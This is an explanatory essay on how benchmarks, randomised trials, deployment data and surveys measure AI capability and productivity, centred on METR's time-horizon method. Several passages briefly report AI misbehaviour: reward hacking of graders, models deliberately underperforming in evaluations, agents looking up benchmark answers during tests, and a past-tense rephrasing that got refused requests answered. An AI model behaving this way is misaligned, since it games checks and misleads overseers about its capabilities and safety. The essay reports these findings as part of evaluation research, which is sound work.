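# Strengths and blind spots of benchmarks, randomised trials, deployment data and surveys as evidence about AI capabilities

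## What counts as evidence of AI capability

An AI system's capability is what it can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Most claims about capability, and about how much AI helps people work, rest on four kinds of evidence: benchmarks, randomised trials, deployment data and surveys. These claims matter outside research because the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly, and developers tie their own safety commitments to test results (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*).

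A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers run in the same way on many AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, maintains one of the best known. Models attempt a large suite of tasks that people have also completed, and METR measures each task's difficulty by how long the people took (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR then reports each system's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the system can complete it at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported the latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

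In a randomised trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI. METR ran one with experienced open-source software developers in early 2025. The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, METR randomly marked each one "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", and the developers recorded how long the work took. In an update on this research, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

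Deployment data are records from the ordinary use of AI, such as usage logs, transcripts and counts of finished work. In a 2025 study summarised by METR (2026), Tamkin and McCrory matched conversations with the chatbot Claude to a US catalogue of occupational tasks. They used a language model to estimate how long each task would take with and without the chatbot.

A survey collects self-reports, meaning people's own estimates of a quantity. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer on speed was 3x, according to METR's report.

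### System, person, organisation

People who argue about AI often conflate three quantities: what a system can do alone, what a person achieves with it, and what an organisation or economy gains from it. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Reality Check*. They match benchmarking to "first-order" effects, the immediate output of a system. In their view, studying whether AI assistants improve the quality of work, or how productivity gains will change employment, requires other methods that involve people.

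Benchmarks mainly show what a system does alone, and estimating what a person achieves with it takes much more information. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of time horizons, points out that a 50% time horizon of two hours does not mean that people can hand over every task shorter than two hours, since some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation. A better model may need half as many interventions, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to sort out. To estimate a speedup, researchers would have to know how long the person spends writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people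 performed with its help.

Trials give the most direct evidence of what a person can do with AI. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (a program that further trains a model) run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after roughly 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speedup. Because both groups had AI, this figure measures the advantage of one model over the other and doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

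For organisations, the most direct evidence is a record of finished output. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, analysed 28 million workflows, and O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* passes on the result: workflow throughput rose 59%, while the median team's throughput on the main branch, where accepted code ends up, fell 7%. So individual developers can produce far more code without their team shipping more of it. (The fall is for the median team, though, and a minority of teams could be shipping a lot more.)

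METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to estimate the same kind of quantity for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3x to 3x. He also reports that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

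The 3x from the survey, the 1.8x from the pilot and the 2x at Anthropic describe different things. The survey figure is a belief about the speed of a person's work, the pilot figure compares two models on one script, and the Anthropic figure is the pace at which a company's models improve.

Estimated productivity gains from AI are much smaller for a whole economy than for individual tasks. Tamkin and McCrory estimate a time saving of 80% where people use Claude, but an aggregate productivity gain of only about 17%, mostly because people regularly used Claude for only about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages. Imas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that even a sound task-level result may not show up in national statistics, partly because participants in small studies often get instructions and training that ordinary workers may lack.

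Surveys can ask about any of these quantities. What they record in each case is what people believe.

### Counterfactuals, validity and selection

The counterfactual is what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe it for the same person and task. For example, a developer who has fixed a bug with AI cannot then fix it for the first time without AI. Trials estimate the counterfactual from a control group, surveys from respondents' guesses, and Tamkin and McCrory from a language model's guesses. Researchers who use a control group must also decide what "without AI" means. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who run such studies and found that some control groups had only basic internet search, while others could consult human experts. The same AI tool will look more or less useful depending on which of these it is compared with.

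Internal validity is whether a study's result is true of the people, tasks and systems it studied. If participants in the no-AI group secretly use a chatbot, the trial partly compares AI users with other AI users, which weakens its internal validity.

External validity is whether a study's result also holds for other people, tasks, settings or systems. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much, so the result may not hold in law firms.

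Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is named after. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a hiring system that predicts how long employees stay in a job. Even if the predictions are accurate, they don't measure diligence, so an employer who reads a low score as a lack of diligence is mistaken.

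A selection effect is an error that arises when the cases people observe differ systematically from the cases that matter. Employers, as Mukundan and colleagues note, see job performance mainly for the applicants they hired. One can often work out whether a selection effect makes an estimate too high or too low. When METR repeated its developer trial in late 2025, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The trial therefore missed the tasks where AI helps most, and its estimate of how much AI helps was probably too low. Chat transcripts have the opposite problem, since people tend to bring Claude the tasks that it speeds up.

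A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance variation. Researchers usually build it so that, over many repetitions of the study, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. The interval around METR's estimate of a 19% increase in time ran from 2% to 39%, so chance alone was an unlikely explanation for the slowdown. Confidence intervals don't account for bias in how the sample was selected. A badly selected sample can give a narrow interval around the wrong number, and a larger sample selected the same way narrows the interval without correcting the error.

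### Converting between units

Some studies give the change in time and others a multiplier. Speed uplift, the multiplier, is time without AI divided by time with AI for a stated set of tasks, and 1x means no difference. If AI changes the time a task takes by a fraction *c*, counting extra time as positive, then

speed uplift = 1 / (1 + *c*)

and in the other direction the share of time saved is 1 − 1/uplift.

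| Change in time | Time with AI ÷ time without | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 1.19 | 0.84x |
| 4% less | 0.96 | 1.04x |
| 18% less | 0.82 | 1.22x |
| 50% less | 0.50 | 2x |
| 67% less | 0.33 | 3x |
| 80% less | 0.20 | 5x |

Time savings of 67% and 80% look similar, but they are speedups of 3x and 5x. Savings can never exceed 100%, while speedups have no upper limit, so the same result can sound modest or spectacular depending on which unit a headline uses.

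When a change in time taken is converted to a speed multiplier, each end of the interval converts separately, and the ends swap places because less time means a higher multiplier. METR estimated that the ten original developers who returned for its later trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. That is a multiplier of 1.22x, with an interval from 0.92x (9% more time) to 1.61x (38% less).

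Averaging the speedups on individual tasks can also overstate the overall speedup. Suppose AI makes one of two one-hour jobs five times faster and does nothing for the other. The mean of 5x and 1x is 3x, but the two hours of work now take one hour and twelve minutes, an overall speedup of 1.67x.

The word "faster" is ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues mention studies in which developers with AI assistants completed certain tasks "20–30% faster". If that means 20–30% less time, the uplift is 1.25x to 1.43x. If it means 20–30% more work per hour, the uplift is 1.2x to 1.3x. Neither calculation accounts for the way AI changes which tasks people choose to do. To address this, METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value.

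### METR's comparison of the four kinds

In its May 2026 survey report, METR compares the four kinds of evidence in a short list of pros and cons. Most of the items come without data, so the list's claims still need testing.

METR describes benchmarks as standardised and highly replicable. They cost a fair amount to build, but researchers can then cheaply rerun them with changes to see how much the method matters. However, METR considers their external validity doubtful, because scores probably overstate what systems do in real-world use, and sees a bias towards tasks that are cheap to grade. It is also hard to tell what a given score implies for the quantities people care about. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern, noting that rapidly improving scores show some progress towards automating AI research but that it is unclear how directly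 they translate into productivity.

METR says trials are carefully controlled and "perhaps highly externally valid", but very expensive, and that their results are also hard to map to the quantity of interest. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed sound less hopeful about external validity. They describe recruits who differ from the people of interest, and users whose skill with AI keeps changing, so the same group might perform differently six months later. When a new model comes out, researchers can simply rerun a benchmark, but to repeat a trial they have to recruit new people, and by then the result for the old model may be mostly of historical interest.

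Deployment data are vast and relatively cheap, and they cover a wide range of tasks, but METR rightly points out that they suffer from selection effects and are often hard to reason about. METR's own late-2025 trial also had a selection problem, which was serious enough that METR called its data an unreliable signal. Randomisation protects the comparison between tasks within a trial, but it doesn't correct for selection in which tasks enter the trial.

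Surveys are cheap, broad and easy to run inside AI companies, and they can address questions that would otherwise be intractable, but their numerical estimates are less reliable. Developers in the early-2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. That trial had only 16 developers, and METR knows of no other study that collected survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. Respondents to other surveys probably overestimate AI's effect too, but by an unknown amount.

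Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together because different metrics can make up for each other's weaknesses. This works best when their errors run in different directions. If METR is right, benchmarks, transcripts and self-reports all tend to overstate AI's benefits, so agreement among them is weaker support than it looks. A trial that has lost its keenest AI users tends to understate those benefits, so it is more useful alongside the other three than its small sample would suggest.

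### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues define the "evaluation gap" as the failure of pre-deployment test results to reliably predict real-world utility or risk, and they trace it to three limitations.

Many benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that they do not measure the capability they are meant to measure. In multiple-choice tests, for instance, models can find the right answer through shortcuts. If a model has seen the questions in training, its score may reflect memorisation instead of skill.

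Even a sound benchmark does not reliably predict how a model will behave in deployment. When researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models.

Testers also cannot foresee every way a system will fail. Some models that refused a harmful request complied when the user rephrased it in the past tense.

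A test can make a system look more useful than it is by overstating how well it copes with real work, and a safety test can make it look less dangerous than it is by missing a failure. Bengio and colleagues also report experiments in which models deliberately underperformed during evaluations. In those cases the test understates capability, so one can't correct benchmark scores by applying a standard discount to all of them.

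Their evidence dates from before December 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, but the gap has not obviously closed. METR's November 2026 update added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models did much worse on these than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to quantify the gap. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI can handle are 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times Google's figure. The direction of the gap fits the evidence from METR and from Bengio and colleagues, but its size is harder to trust. Naam derived the benchmark estimates by converting scores on a general capability index into METR-style time horizons, so any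 error in that conversion affects both ratios. So do any differences between the tasks in METR's suite and those that staff at OpenAI and Google give their models.

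## How benchmarks turn test results into a score

A benchmark score depends on decisions the benchmark's builders make before any model attempts a task. They choose the tasks, write a grader, often time people on the same work, and decide which tools and how large a budget the model gets. METR's suite of software tasks is a useful example because METR documents most of these decisions.

### From tasks to a score

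According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task must be self-contained and clearly specified, with success criteria that a program can check. These requirements exclude much ordinary work, which depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with an existing codebase or other people's opinions.

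The grader is the rule, usually a program, that turns a model's output into a mark. For a multiple-choice question, it compares the model's answer with a key. For a programming task, it may run the code against a set of tests, which can pass code that a project's maintainers would reject. Even a very simple grader can measure something other than the intended skill. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmarks, gives no marks for answers that aren't in the required format on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. One model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% on it, while random guessing would earn 25%.

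To find out how hard each task is for people, METR pays professionals to attempt it. They average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For times of two hours and eight hours, this gives four hours, which is twice the shorter time and half the longer one, while the ordinary mean gives five. The professionals start each task without prior context, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need in their day-to-day job.

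Next, testers wrap the model in a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and passes back the results of its actions. METR tries scaffolds on a small development set of tasks, fixes spurious failures, and then moves to a separate test set with limits on time and the amount of text the model may process.

These settings can change a score a lot. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, its reported accuracy on GPQA Diamond was 65%. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got a mean of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but can't say which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt they used.

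For the real test, METR runs the model six times on each task, roughly 1,000 runs in all. It then uses software and staff to check for reward hacking, where a model satisfies the grader without doing the task as intended. Several people review the suspicious runs before METR sets the final scores. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need repairs.

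Testing a new model costs only computing and some staff time, because the tasks, graders and records of how long humans took already exist. Anyone with the same tasks and settings can also repeat the test. Epoch AI publishes its task code and, for most of the benchmarks it runs, a log of every answer. METR publishes its data and analysis code but keeps some tasks private, so outsiders can redo its calculations more easily than its runs.

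Most of the work comes earlier, in building the tasks, but maintaining them takes work too. When METR revised its suite in early 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. It usually removed or changed a task because the description was confusing, the grader made mistakes, or the task was easy to reward-hack.

### Sampling error

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the tasks that its builders could have included, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of the score is

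standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a score of 60% on 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. When two models face the same tasks, comparing their results task by task makes differences between them easier to detect than their separate standard errors suggest.

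Running each task several times makes a score only somewhat more precise. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a benchmark had 100 such tasks and the model got the mixed ones right half the time, the standard error would be 5.0 points with one run per task, 4.2 with six, and 4.1 with unlimited runs. The remaining error comes from which tasks the builders happened to pick.

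### What a percentage can't show

Suppose model A can do only easy tasks, and model B can do easy and hard ones. On a benchmark with 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, A scores 90% and B scores 100%. If the builders had chosen 10 easy tasks and 90 hard ones, A would score 10% and B would still score 100%. Both benchmarks rank the models correctly, but B's lead is 10 points on the first and 90 on the second, because it depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the models.

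A percentage score can support the claim that one system is better than another, but not that it is twice as good or that progress has sped up. Those claims require a scale on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges results from many benchmarks into one number per model. It relies on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) spells out the equation for a companion index of mathematical ability:

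probability of a correct answer = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success on that question rises with ability. A fitting procedure searches for the values that best reproduce the observed right and wrong answers.

The models don't all have to take the same tests. If an old model and an intermediate one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the intermediate one and a new model were both tested on a hard benchmark, the method can place all three on one scale. The scale can therefore cover many years, even if no single benchmark stayed informative throughout.

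The zero and unit of Epoch AI's maths index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 130 and GPT-5's to 150 to make the index comparable with the ECI, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. But if the equation fits, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given question by the same factor, wherever on the scale the model starts. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

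A scale like this makes it possible to test whether progress has accelerated. Epoch AI compared several trend lines on four measures, using data from 2023 or later in most cases. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of them (the ECI, the maths index and METR's time horizon). On these three, the trend was two to three times as steep among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as among other models. It found no such evidence on the fourth, which uses unusual machine-learning problems and allows five attempts and no outside tools. The three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models directly on such tasks. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration may be less general than it looks.

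An index can't be broader than the benchmarks that go into it. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the ECI both tried tasks from Epoch AI's actual work and fell short of the standard it expects of its employees. Researchers still rely on the index for big questions. For example, Mowshowitz notes that METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on ECI progress before and after October 2025.

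### The time horizon

METR's time horizon uses almost the same equation, but in place of an abstract difficulty it puts the time a skilled person needs. For a task of length *t* and a model with a 50% horizon of *h*,

probability of success = σ(*β* · log₂(*h* / *t*))

The logarithm is the number of times the task's length must double to reach the horizon, and the slope *β* is how fast the chance of success falls with each doubling. METR fits this curve to a model's successes and failures, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

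If a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6, a one-hour task is three doublings below the horizon, so the model's probability of success is σ(0.6 × 3) = σ(1.8), or about 86%.

| Task length for a person | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon comes from running the calculation backwards. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so 0.6 × log₂(8 / *t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. That puts the task 2.31 doublings below the 50% horizon, at about 1.6 hours. The ratio between the two horizons was similar for a real model, GPT-5. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, cites METR's original results of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope of about 0.56.

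For jobs that need 98% reliability, the same curve gives a horizon of only about five minutes, though the data don't support extending the curve that far. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken tasks could distort the result.

If the horizon doubles from 8 to 16 hours and the slope stays the same, the chance of success on a one-hour task rises from 86% to 92%. This is an improvement, but a much smaller one than "twice as long" suggests.

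A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with this horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others. The parts of a long task must also be connected, so METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

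The comparison is also with someone like a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. An experienced member of the team might do the same job much faster. The number applies to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

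### How far to trust the human times

The method assumes that each time the human completion time of a task doubles, the task becomes harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

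METR's revised estimates put GPT-4's time horizon at about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at an hour. The models between them therefore crossed this flat stretch, and the growth METR measured there probably overstates their improvement. Elsewhere the curve is close to a straight line, which gives more confidence in the growth measured for more recent models.

METR's analysis treats the human times as exact, although they are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with this uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

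If the recorded human completion times are all too long by the same factor, every time horizon is too long by that factor, but the growth rate is unchanged. Only an error that varies with task length can change the growth rate. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data can't rule out.

### Saturation and the cost of long tasks

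A benchmark saturates when the best models solve nearly everything in it, leaving better models little room to score higher. METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model fails half the time, has no maximum. Saturation instead makes its confidence interval very wide, because the model fails too few tasks for METR to estimate that length precisely.

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

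A few tasks can strongly affect such an estimate. *How to game the METR plot* criticises an earlier set of results for this reason, because only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered. If those 14 tasks alone determined the curve, and its slope were 0.6, succeeding on eight of them instead of seven would lengthen the horizon by about 40%. The other tasks in the suite reduce this effect but do not eliminate it.

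METR's revision in early 2026 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from about 2.3 hours to about 3.6, although the model was the same. The rise came mainly from the change in tasks and partly from chance variation between runs. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

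People had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks in a timed test. METR estimated the times for the other 26, because timing people on such long tasks is expensive. If three skilled people each spent 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, a single human time would cost $12,000, and 30 such tasks would cost $360,000, not counting payments to people who tried and failed. Somebody also has to design each task, write a grader that can judge a week's work, and check that no shortcut gets past it. The suite may not stay useful for long, because models keep improving. In March, Cotra thought METR might struggle to build software tasks that could keep up with them through the end of the year.

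### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results on an extended suite, with tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. They found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. METR's first estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

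Comparing that week with the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is a risky way to estimate a rate of progress, because the interval around the 12 hours was very wide and the new tasks may be harder or easier for AI than old tasks of the same length.

Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal notes, and their errors could grow with task length. Suppose the estimators are right about one-hour tasks but estimate 30 hours for tasks that really take 15. An apparent rise from 1 hour to 30, nearly five doublings, would really be a rise from 1 hour to 15, nearly four. If the measured doubling time were 3.6 months, the true one would be about 4.5 months. The broad finding of very fast growth would still hold, but forecasts that extend the trend by a few years would change a lot.

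Models remain weak on the tasks that call for judgement, but they are improving. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. However, Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Researchers can't convert these results into a time horizon. No program can decide whether a proposed evaluation is worth running, so researchers have to read and score each one, and the test loses the easy reruns that make benchmarks attractive. There are also few judgement tasks. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

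## Why benchmark scores can mislead about real work

Even when a program can grade a task, it usually checks only part of what makes the work useful. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each one, a model writes a code change and the grader runs tests on it. The people who maintain those projects also care whether the code is readable and follows their conventions, which the tests don't check.

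### What the tests miss

In March 2026 METR published a study of how much this matters. Four active maintainers from three of the projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to merge them. Five models had written the code, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 pull requests, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

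Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, and they reject some good code whoever wrote it. To account for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was still 24 percentage points below the automated score on average (standard error 2.7 points), or roughly 32% compared with 56%. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as a case where a passing result is not good enough to use.

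Some rejections were about code quality, such as verbose code or ignored conventions. In other cases the change broke something else in the project, or didn't fix the problem even though the tests passed. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it produced more changes that passed without working properly. Many of Claude Opus 4's remaining failures were only about quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

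METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, without the feedback and chance to revise that a human contributor usually gets. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the complaints. The 68% baseline is somewhat uncertain because maintainers may have recognised old changes from their own projects, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted AI scores too low. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

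The study gives only weak evidence about trends. Merge rates appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

### Broken tasks

Sometimes the task itself is at fault. OpenAI used to recommend SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and a researcher examined in detail. They judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and their count was 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate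 of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. (The true share could be higher, since nobody looked as closely at the tasks that the filter let through.)

Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them. Some tests require details that the instructions never mentioned, so they fail correct solutions. Some instructions leave out a requirement or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little and pass incomplete fixes. The engineers judged overly lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, so most of the broken tasks probably make scores too low.

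The top score of 80.3% still looks odd. If between 27.4% and 34.1% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score between 66% and 73%. The best model must therefore have passed a fair number of broken tasks too. It may have guessed some unstated requirements correctly, and weak tests may have accepted some incomplete work.

Benchmarks with written answers have errors too. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard academic questions, are likely wrong. If so, a model with perfect knowledge would score only about 70% on those subjects. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge four more.

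### Leaked answers

Researchers call it contamination when benchmark questions and their answers end up in a model's training data. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the tasks and can solve a share *p* of the rest, then

score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

Contamination, where models have memorised some of a benchmark's tasks, can raise their scores while shrinking the gap between them. If two models would solve 50% and 80% of the tasks without memorisation, but both have memorised a fifth of them, they score 60% and 84%, and the gap falls from 30 points to 24. OpenAI cites contamination as one of its reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, whose problems and solutions come from public code.

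Agents can also find the answers during the test, which you would not be able to tell from the final scores alone. Kirgis and colleagues collect examples from logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. In cybersecurity tests, agents found the solutions in blog posts. Web-browsing agents went to the site that hosted the benchmark's dataset, and coding agents looked up later versions of a project in its history.

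Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using its questions. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this with teaching to the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The student does get better at something, but the score rises more than the general ability it is supposed to indicate.

Benchmark developers usually guard against leaks by keeping most of the questions private, but then outsiders can't check those questions for the kinds of fault that OpenAI found. Privacy also doesn't help when later events reveal the answer. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) estimates that about 5% of the tasks in one benchmark, GDPval, assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a newer model with web access can look up what happened.

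### Which tasks get in

Benchmark builders prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and models tend to do better on those. Hong and colleagues gave models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement or for picking up a style from examples. A benchmark made only of clearly defined tasks would therefore overstate how well models do the whole job. The study covered only 11 tasks from one organisation, so we can't tell from it how large that error is in general.

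Even when a benchmark is graded well, its mix of tasks can be far from the mix in real life. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) classified 18,707 consumer health questions from six benchmarks. Managing a chronic disease accounted for 5.5% of the questions, but chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the US. Preventive care accounted for 2.7% of the questions and 23% of the visits.

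Suppose a model gives good answers to 60% of questions about chronic disease and 90% of other questions. It would score 88% on a benchmark with the first mix and 78% on one with the second. If it were better at chronic disease than at other topics, the first benchmark would give the lower score. Rajkomar and colleagues show only that the benchmarks contain little evidence about the neglected topics, not that models do worse on them. Visits to doctors are also an imperfect standard, because people may ask a chatbot about different things.

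### Right once or right every time

Most headline scores give the success rate on a single try. Someone handing a routine job to a model also needs to know how often the model will fail when it repeats that job or does a slightly different version. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers ran each question six times on 18 models.

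Their strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all four variants right on four tries each, 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answered a question correctly on *c* of its six runs, the chance that four runs drawn from those six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. To get the score for a family, the researchers multiply the results for its four questions. The measure is harsh. With five correct runs out of six, the chance is 5/15, so one slip in 24 runs cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%.

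The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure. Differences between models were also larger on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 29.4 points, compared with 6.6 points on a single try.

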